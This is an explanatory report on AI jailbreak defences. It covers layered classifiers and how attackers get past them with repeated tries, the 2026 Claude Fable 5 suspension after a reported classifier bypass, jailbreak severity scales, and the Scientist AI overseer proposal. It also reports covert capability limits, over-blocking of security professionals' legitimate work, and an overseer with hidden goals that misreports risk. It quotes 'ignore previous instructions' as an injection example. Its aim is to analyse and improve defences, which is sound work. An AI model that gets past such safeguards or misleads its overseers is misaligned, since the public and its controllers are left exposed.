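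Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended fields. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies (2025) about his team's work at the institute, reports that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some guardrails cover only one field, and a field with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying honest customers. The institute even found that models answered some forbidden requests without a jailbreak.

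In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI, the non-profit that helped test Inkling, tests four named models under the same conditions. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems six months apart, biological misuse (AI Security Institute) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
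| Other harmful content and biological misuse (Davies) | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight and closed models (Davies) | 15 times easier to jailbreak | Baseline |
| Four named models, July 2026 (FAR.AI) | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro: under $300 each | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: nothing found below about $14,000 |

FAR.AI's attacks on the two strongest models failed up to a certain cost, but someone with more money or a better idea might succeed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

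The AI Security Institute found that safeguards on open-weight models failed much faster than those on well-defended closed models, but in about the same time as those on closed models from less careful developers or on closed models in less defended fields. A developer that withholds its weights but neglects its guardrails therefore gains little protection against a skilled attacker. It can still ban the attacker and fix the fault, which it could not do if people had downloaded the model.

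### How layers combine

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, discusses layers at length. It isn't wholly separate from the tests above, because staff of the UK institute served in its secretariat. The report describes the layers as independent and compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together limit infectious disease although none works perfectly alone.

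How much protection layers add depends heavily on whether they fail independently. In the earlier example of three layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests, 0.1% get through if the failures are independent, and 10% if all three miss the same requests.

Real systems probably fall between these extremes, and even a small overlap in what the layers miss can let many more harmful requests through. Suppose that all three layers miss the same 1% of harmful requests and fail independently on the rest. If each layer still misses 10% overall, about 1.1% of harmful requests get through all three, eleven times as many as with full independence. Adding a fourth layer that misses the same 1% would only reduce this to about 1.0%. Past a certain point, a developer gains more by adding a layer that fails on different requests than by adding another similar one.

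Attackers can also try more than once. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one try gets through | At least one success in 20 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent layers) | 2% | 63% |
| 1.1% (small shared blind spot) | 20% | Almost certain |
| 10% (identical failures) | 88% | Almost certain |

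So even the ideal system, which stops 999 harmful requests in 1,000, will probably fail at least once against someone who can make 1,000 independent tries. Repeating the same words may fail every time, because those tries aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025 update) found that sophisticated attackers given ten tries got past safeguards about half the time, a rate that had been falling slightly with newer models. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and at least one of 50 would succeed 97% of the time. The reported figures come from developers and concern prompt injection, in which someone feeds a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards, so they don't measure how well weapons classifiers resist attack.

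#### What makes the layers stronger or weaker

If a developer trains its input and output classifiers on the same examples, a kind of request missing from those examples is likely to get past both. Layers that use different information should miss fewer of the same requests, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they combined a probe with a text classifier. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which sophisticated attacks defeated several layers of safeguards because they were designed to break each one.

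The layers least likely to fail in the same way as a text classifier are outside the AI system. The layers in the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues include controls on the materials needed for a biological attack and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Someone who has persuaded a chatbot to give instructions still has to buy the materials, and wording that gets past a classifier has no effect on a supplier's check of the order.

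Banning an account after 20 suspicious requests limits the attacker to the middle column of the table. If the layers fail independently, this cuts the attacker's chance of success per account from 63% to 2%. The ban does little when the layers all fail on the same requests, because the attacker still succeeds 88% of the time before it takes effect.

Bans work only if the operator notices attempted misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that some misuse is hard to detect, and that enforcement can hinder legitimate safety research. Checking customers' identities before giving them access makes it harder for banned users to return.

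Rate limits give the operator more time to notice an attack, though they do not change the odds that any one try succeeds. At ten tries a day, 1,000 tries take 100 days, or about three months.

Rapid repair of jailbreaks can interrupt a weapons project, which would need answers to many questions, probably over a long period. If the operator finds and fixes a universal jailbreak within a week, the attacker has to find another to continue. This works well when jailbreaks are scarce, but AI Frontiers describes research that used simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. An operator fixing one a week could still have many left after a year.

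Operators know how often they ban people and how quickly they fix faults, but outsiders mostly don't. Bengio and colleagues found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring, and that evidence of how well safeguards work in real use is limited. A test that measures how long an expert takes to find a jailbreak may understate a system's protection if it leaves out bans and fixes.

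### What expert hours measure

An expert-hours figure is the amount of skilled labour needed to find a first universal jailbreak under the conditions of a particular test. Testing laboratories rate safes similarly, by how many minutes an expert with tools needs to break in. This is a sensible way to compare products, but anyone who obtains a working jailbreak can use it on the same system until the operator repairs the fault, whereas breaking into one safe does not open others of the same model.

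The earlier system in the UK institute's comparison took ten minutes to break because someone else had already found the weakness and made it public. That person may have spent a week finding it, but the next attacker could use it with almost no effort. How long a safeguard delays attackers therefore depends on whether the person who finds a jailbreak keeps it secret, reports it to the developer, sells it or posts it online. This is one reason AI Frontiers calls for better channels for outside researchers to report what they find.

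#### The number of capable attackers

Work that takes a specialist in attacking AI systems seven hours might be impossible for most people who want a biological weapon. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. We cannot tell from the time taken whether a hundred people in the world could have done the same work or a hundred thousand, and the risk is very different in the two cases.

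The hours one group of testers needs are also a poor guide to how many another group will need. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge spent about 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak. The systems, questions and scoring were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the gap surely comes from skill. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's make-up, instructions, tools and number of rounds can all change what it finds, and that its failure to find a problem does not mean the risk is low. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute published a case study of a related fault in tests of AI monitors, where the choice of attacks can make claims about a monitor's reliability misleading.

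Dollar estimates like FAR.AI's help a little, because money can buy software as well as labour. But they don't measure how many people have the skill to spend the money well.

#### The accuracy of the answers

In its comparison of the two systems, the AI Security Institute warns that a model can comply with a request without giving correct information or information a novice could use. The institute's jailbreaks produced answers about as accurate as an unguarded model's, so the important question is how much an unguarded model would help.

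The institute asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Some used leading models, and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times higher for those with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). As a hypothetical example, if 20% had succeeded with the internet alone, about 54% would have succeeded with AI.

This effect is large, and the evidence gives little support to the idea that jailbreaks are harmless because the answers are bad. However, writing feasible instructions is still some way from carrying them out, and further from making a weapon.

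#### Rating more than the hours

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale that covers several of these gaps for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

- capability gain, or how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow;
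- capability scope, or how many kinds of attack it works for;
- ease of deployment;
- ease of discovery.

Expert hours are mainly relevant to the last of these. The Forum treats capability gain as the most important score and lets it limit the others, so a jailbreak that helps someone do what a cheap criminal service already offers gets a low rating, however easy it was to find. This seems right, although the same jailbreak could get a lower rating later simply because unguarded tools had improved. Even a narrow jailbreak can be worrying, as the US government's reaction to one reported in Claude Fable 5 showed. The scale is a draft, open for comments until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet.

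### Results from late 2026

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported a test of data filtering in open-weight models that work with proteins. Filtering removed the dangerous abilities effectively and selectively, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues gave a similar warning about their filtered language models.

*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help. The test had no human defenders, and the institute ran it without the safeguards that normally stop a model from assisting in attacks, so the result shows what the models can do and is not evidence that those safeguards are weak. It does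 mean that a safeguard failure could do more harm. Safeguards that experts can break in a few hours might be acceptable for a model that can do an apprentice's work but unacceptable for one that can take over a network by itself.

In its trends report, the institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare. It does not claim that safeguards will prevent all misuse. Developers can reach any given level of ability more cheaply each year, so someone will eventually release a model with that ability and no effective safeguards.

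Open models already lag only a short time behind closed ones in cybersecurity. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

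## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with guardrails, because it thought the model too dangerous to release without them. Three days later, after Amazon researchers had found a way around the guardrails, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and the company withdrew the model for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier. This is the clearest case so far of a product whose release depended on a separate layer of safeguards.

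### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Two months earlier, it had released a model of similar ability, Claude Mythos Preview, only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for security specialists and companies that run critical software. The company feared that criminals would use such a model to find and exploit software flaws. By June, it judged its new safeguards robust enough to release a guarded version to everyone else.

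A customer's access depended on which classifiers the company left on:

| Version | Hacking requests | Biology and chemistry requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, for the general public | Diverted to an older model | Mostly diverted to an older model |
| Mythos 5, for Glasswing members | Answered | Diverted, as for the public |
| Biology programme, planned at launch | Diverted | Answered |

The older model was Claude Opus 4.8, and users got a notice whenever it answered in Fable 5's place. Another classifier screened for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. The competitor can copy some of a closed model's abilities this way without stealing the weights, and could then release the copy without safeguards.

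In Anthropic's early data, these classifiers diverted at least one request in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, customers got effectively the same performance as with Mythos 5. The diversions mostly affected biologists, chemists and security specialists.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic gave up some hidden limits the day after the launch, when AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Customers can't inspect a closed model, so they have trouble detecting such limits unless the company discloses them.

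#### The tests before launch

Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. One testing partner sent the model harmful hacking requests, both plainly worded and disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first session, as Anthropic disclosed in its launch post.

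The company wanted to make any remaining universal jailbreak so slow and expensive to find that it could notice and stop an attacker first. It did not claim that the safeguards were unbreakable. To look for attacks spread over many requests, it began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

Much of this testing was meant to find universal jailbreaks. The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension was, by Anthropic's account, a narrow one. Willison had warned in 2025 that focusing on universal jailbreaks could leave worrying gaps of this sort.

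### Three days on sale

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* carries a Reuters report, based on one unnamed source, that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns with senior officials that week. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so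 it had a lot to lose from a scandal. Jacobs's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* puts Amazon's investment at $13 billion so far, with up to $20 billion more to come.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not give specific details of the security concern. The order barred every foreign national from both models, and Fortune (2026) reports that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

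Export controls were a poor fit for the problem. They restrict who may use a technology, but the fault was in what the classifiers let through. An American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign one. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had the hacking abilities that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block. Even some supporters of export controls on AI were puzzled. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that the order "was not well thought-out", since it stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British staff from doing research.

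Because the weights were closed, Anthropic could comply the same evening. But customers who had done nothing wrong also lost the model, and supporters of open weights complain about this kind of dependence.

### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to target the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It works alongside Fable 5's other safeguards, which include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and later analysing traffic for patterns of misuse.

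#### What the 99% figure covers

The figure applies to one technique. The body of Jacobs's article reports this correctly, but the subheading states that the company claims to block "nearly all known exploits", which is far broader than Anthropic's claim. The figure also does not measure how well the classifier would do against someone who knew about the repair and altered the technique to get round it. Anthropic does not give the number of attempts behind the figure or say how much their wording varied.

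Even with a 99% block rate for the original technique, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that in these rare cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Whether the answers would help an attacker matters more for security than the percentage, and is harder for outsiders to check.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers agree both sets are "extraordinarily strong". Press coverage relied on Anthropic for this claim, so it is weaker evidence than an evaluation published by CAISI. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government had suspended a product whose original safeguards its own experts rated very highly.

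Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block the request, the user may get much the same answer. This fits Anthropic's view that the answers were never dangerous. It also suggests that the repair did more to restore confidence in the guardrail than to keep information from attackers.

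#### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and the dangerous ones start at 80. If the company blocks everything above 80, a rewording that lowers the score by 10 lets some dangerous requests through. If it blocks everything above 50, the same rewording lets through only requests that would have scored between 50 and 60, which are mostly harmless. However, the classifier then also blocks all the harmless requests between 50 and 80.

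Fable 5 launched with a much wider safety margin than any earlier Claude model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about its restrictions from the start. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it doesn't say how many more. Some of these false positives are hard to avoid, because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it both have to find it first.

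In a later post, Anthropic set out which hacking-related requests it wants the classifiers to stop:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
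| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging; installing security updates; analysing malware | Allow, with some false alarms |

Much of the second row is part of security professionals' jobs, so the policy blocks a lot of their legitimate work.

### Whether the bypass was serious

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because less capable models could produce the same results. Models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. On these results, attackers would have gained nothing from Amazon's examples that they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic concludes that the technique reached only into the safety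 margin and involved routine defensive work.

The government treated the bypass as a matter of national security, but its letter did not explain why, so its reasons have to be inferred. Fable 5 had the strongest hacking abilities of any model Anthropic had built, and only the safeguards kept the public from using them. Someone had got past those safeguards within days. Officials could not have known at once whether the technique would work only for easy flaws, and a mistake might have done great harm.

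The main dispute is over how far the technique could have gone. Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers obtained, and their technique might have produced worse ones. Anthropic is willing to let Fable 5 find only flaws that other models can also find. But a request to check code may look the same whether its flaws are easy or hard to find, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. A classifier that reads the answer has more information, but it would still have to judge what rival models can do. So a technique that gets easy flaws past the classifiers might get hard ones past them too. Anthropic says that this technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-class models, but the only evidence it gives is the comparison on Amazon's examples.

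The post's description of the bypass as routine defensive work is also hard to reconcile with its own list of categories. In that list, finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk dual use, but writing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic says in the same post that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The one demonstration may well have been harmless, given that Haiku 4.5 could produce it, but it still looks like a kind of output that Anthropic wants the classifiers to stop.

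On the published evidence, Anthropic is probably right that Amazon's examples added little to what attackers could already do. But a government that had not yet seen the comparison had some reason to want a pause. That reason justifies a few days of caution much better than it justifies an order covering every foreigner in the world. The lifting of the controls doesn't show that officials accepted Anthropic's argument, since the repair alone may have satisfied them. In August, AI Frontiers was still calling the jailbreak "alleged".

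Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust against jailbreaks. It classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor. Claims on social media of more serious ones remain unconfirmed. If full robustness is impossible and one minor bypass is enough to take a model off the market, no guarded model this capable could stay on sale for long. Developers and governments need some way to agree on which bypasses matter.

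### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members, and published an early version in July. It rates jailbreaks for hacking from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The level comes from adding up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of use in an attack, and ease of discovery. The Frontier Model Forum's later scale uses mostly the same criteria.

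If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have rated as more serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

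If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension would also rate 0 by the same logic. Measuring what a jailbreak adds to existing tools makes sense, whoever proposes it, but the result would be more persuasive if someone other than Anthropic had scored this case.

Another difficulty is that the first score takes time, because somebody has to test what other models can do. Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report, but the order came three days after the launch. Earlier testing would help. Jacobs reports that a new executive order asks companies to give the government access to models 30 days before release, and Anthropic has also promised officials early access to its safeguards.

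The Frontier Model Forum's scale appeared in November and may be a successor to Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware finds the two strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the new one. The Forum groups its four scores under severity and likelihood. A top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as a model with no safeguards, and a zero means the problem should be handled under ordinary policies and security ratings. The Forum's scale can't be used to settle a dispute like the one in June while it is still a draft.

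### Fable 5 and its successors since July

The best outside evidence on the safeguards after Fable 5's return comes from FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the organisation combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and tried them all on each model. None was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. This is good evidence that Fable 5 resists new combinations of known techniques, but a narrow bypass like Amazon's would not have counted as a universal jailbreak.

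Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 with the same basic arrangement. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* still described classifiers that send flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. The company has also put more effort into verifying users. Security teams can apply for the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 through one verification programme, and life scientists can apply for fewer restrictions through another. Anthropic also plans a version of its safety monitoring that runs on data stored in a customer's own systems, for businesses that don't want Anthropic to keep their conversations.

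Outside the guarded fields, the safeguards seem to reduce performance very little. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

Meanwhile, the models behind the guardrail have become more capable at cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on one cybersecurity test and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, so a bypass that exposed the full model would now give an attacker a more capable model. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 67.6% on the same test without safeguards. That is higher than the score for Mythos 5.1, whose hacking abilities Anthropic offers only to security teams it has verified.

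## Scientist AI, a proposed AI system to oversee other AI systems

AI agents can act much faster than people can check them. An agent that takes one action a second takes 86,400 in a day, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need 1,440 hours, or 180 working days. Reviewers could check a small sample, but they would miss most rare mistakes. Many researchers therefore think that AI systems will have to do much of the checking. They call the problem scalable oversight, a term Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues used in their 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper dealt mainly with training, where it isn't practical for people to judge everything a system does.

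*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion. It proposes checking each of an AI system's actions just before it takes effect, because nobody can test the system before release in every situation it might face. Yoshua Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, an AI system that could do this checking. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), research director Iulian Serban calls the planned system "the ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AI.

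Simple overseers already exist, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, but they look for a few forbidden subjects in text. Scientist AI would have to predict what an action will cause, which is much harder. Deleting a database, for example, can be routine maintenance or sabotage.

### How the overseer would decide

Scientist AI is a predictor. A user gives it a statement and some context, and it returns the probability that the statement is true. It has no goals and keeps no memory from one question to the next. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

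Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe three steps for checking an agent's proposed action:

1. The system works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the action would break the rule under at least one of them.
3. If that probability is above a threshold, the software around the predictor blocks the action.

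As an invented example, suppose the rule forbids disclosing customers' private data, and an agent proposes to email a contractor a sales spreadsheet that includes postcodes. Postcodes count as private under some readings of the rule but not others. If the system estimates a 30% chance that the email breaks a plausible reading, and the threshold is 5%, it blocks the email.

A later version of the rule compares acting with not acting. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the added risk as

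added risk = logit P(harm if allowed) − logit P(harm if withheld)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 if the system blocks an action and 3 in 10,000 if it doesn't. The added risk is about 1.1. A threshold of 0.7, which lets an action roughly double the odds of harm, would block it.

This rule doesn't count dangers that exist anyway against an action, but it allows larger increases in the probability of harm where the danger is already high. An action that raises the probability from 10% to 15% has an added risk of only 0.46, so the same threshold would allow it. The rule also treats doing nothing as safe. An agent running a chemical plant may have to act to prevent an accident, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis and a safe default action.

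### Telling claims from facts

Ordinary language models learn to predict what people would write, including their mistakes, flattery and lies. An overseer trained this way might label an action safe because a person would say so.

To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues want to label every record in the training data as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the result of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records only that a named source said something at a certain time. In their example, the training data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, and the system would work out how likely that claim is to be true.

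It does so by treating the truth of a claim as a possible cause of people making it. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, a component called the Explainer has to propose "X is true" as one explanation, alongside others such as that person's motives. The predictor then estimates the probability of each explanation.

Suppose 500 patients report headaches after taking a drug. If the drug causes headaches, that explains all 500 reports, whereas 500 unrelated lies would each need a separate explanation. But if 499 of the reports repeat the wording of the first, copying becomes a better explanation. The system can detect the copying only if the records show who wrote what and when.

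The distinction would help in overseeing agents. If an agent says that a file transfer is a routine backup, the system records that the agent made this claim and separately assesses whether it is true. An instruction hidden in a web page, such as "ignore previous instructions", is likewise recorded as text that appeared on the page. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection against such tricks, but their safety argument does not cover deliberate attacks on the predictor.

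The method's main weakness is that verified facts are scarce outside mathematics and science. The team assumes that a system trained mostly on claims will still learn what "X is true" means in politics or business, and calls for experiments to test this. The team has also set requirements for the program that would label the data, but has not written it. Somebody will have to decide which statements count as verified, and a mistake would teach the system to treat a falsehood as fact.

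### The 2026 safety argument

A predictor with hidden goals would be a dangerous overseer, because it could report low risks for actions that served those goals. In the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that their training method is very unlikely to produce such a predictor.

The first half of their argument concerns accuracy. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and its data by the rules of probability. The team calls a predictor honest if it approximates these probabilities without regard to what its answers will cause. An honest predictor can still be wrong. The accuracy argument has four premises:

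1. Labelling claims and facts separately gives the predictor a well-defined target.
2. Treating facts as possible causes of claims trains it to explain people's statements instead of imitating them.
3. With enough computing power, its answers approach the posterior.
4. As they do, it becomes vanishingly rare for the predictor to be confident where the posterior is not.

The team doesn't say how much computing power is enough, so the accuracy argument gives no guarantee for a predictor of any particular size.

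The second half concerns safety, and it has three premises.

**Serious harm takes many coordinated errors.** An overseer trying to help an agent escape human control would have to misjudge a long series of actions in the agent's favour without being detected. The argument doesn't cover disasters that a single ordinary mistake could cause.

Two predictors can have the same overall error but make different mistakes. The team argues that dangerous predictors are rare because, among all predictors with a given amount of error, only a tiny fraction make exactly the mistakes a harmful plan needs.

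Training must not reward a predictor for what happens after people use its answers, a rule the team calls consequence invariance. If two predictors are equally accurate, the developer must not prefer one because its forecasts happen to lead to events the developer likes. The rule also forbids choosing between versions by how well they did in use. Observations made after release can enter the training data only for a later predictor, as ordinary records.

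Some forecasts affect whether they come true. If the system publishes a 90% chance that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and the bank may fail. If it publishes 5%, they may leave their money there. Both forecasts could prove accurate, so a predictor free to choose between them could steer events without being wrong. Bengio and colleagues give this choice to separate software that follows explicit, audited rules and might pick the less harmful forecast.

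#### The bound

From these premises the team derives a limit:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

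The proof is only a few lines long. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice. Randomly initialised networks almost never predict as well as trained ones, so researchers can't measure R at low levels of error by generating random networks and counting the dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar error would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

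To show how small R might be, the team imagines an overseer for a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 100 dangerous misjudgments for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The team offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example is still misleading about how overseers fail. A predictor that had never learned to recognise slow emotional harm would make most of the 10,000 errors for the same reason, just as one good jailbreak can defeat several layers of classifiers. The team replies that such a shared failure, if it favoured the harm, would itself have to be rare, which may be true but needs evidence.

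The argument also depends on the posterior being safe to follow. The team measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so a hazard that the training data don't reveal doesn't count as dangerous. The argument also leaves out misuse by people, honest mistakes, agents built on top of the predictor, and several predictors working together. The exclusion of misuse matters most for a reader worried about criminals, because the argument addresses whether the overseer can be trusted, not whether it would stop a determined attacker.

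For readers who doubt that C is small, the paper's appendix gives a simpler result that requires no assumption about C. If the posterior is safe and the predictor gets close enough to it, the predictor is safe too. This result does not apply to predictors that are not yet close to the posterior.

### The earlier bound

An honest predictor may underestimate a danger because it has too little data. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues addresses this by using the most cautious theory that the evidence still supports. The paper compares this to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee acts on its members' highest estimate of harm, it can't underestimate the danger.

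Members are not all equally plausible, so the method drops the least likely theories. Suppose three remain under consideration:

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

The weighted average is 3.2%, so an overseer with a 10% threshold would allow the action. The cautious method would use theory C's estimate of 40% and block it.

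A theory stays in if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every likelier theory. Theory C therefore stays in if α is 0.05 or less. The team proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest remaining estimate, provided that

α < δ × (the probability given to the true theory before seeing any data)

This holds even when the kind of data changes over time, as it does when an agent learns and behaves differently. But the true theory has to be among the candidates, and α may have to be very small. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a million, and the operator wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below one in 20 million. The overseer would then have to take very unlikely theories seriously, some of which would predict disaster from almost anything.

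The team tested the method on a simulated slot machine that had ten levers and exploded if a payout was too high. The agent had up to 25 turns and learned about the levers as it played. With α near zero, the overseer rejected almost every action, so the machine seldom exploded and the agent won little. With α near one, it rejected few actions and the machine exploded often. At values in between, the method did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The result gives little reason to prefer the cautious method in practice, although the test was too simple to be conclusive.

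The test also showed that risk can accumulate across actions under any per-action limit. One overseer in the comparison used the true probabilities and a threshold of 10% per action, yet the machine still exploded often. If an agent takes 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

### Small risks that add up

The same thing happens with much smaller risks when an agent takes many actions. Suppose an overseer permits only actions with at most a 0.01% chance of causing harm, and every action it permits has exactly that risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm in n actions is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

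| Permitted actions | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% |

A limit on the risk of each action does not by itself limit the total risk. An agent that acts once a second takes 10,000 actions in less than three hours. Most real actions would be well below the limit, and the total can also be smaller if the risks are linked. For example, if all 10,000 actions were dangerous only because of one possible software fault, the total risk would be little more than the chance that the fault exists.

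To keep the total risk at 1% over 10,000 actions, the operator would have to lower the limit to about one in a million per action. Checking that an overseer's estimates are right at that level would take records of several million similar actions and their results.

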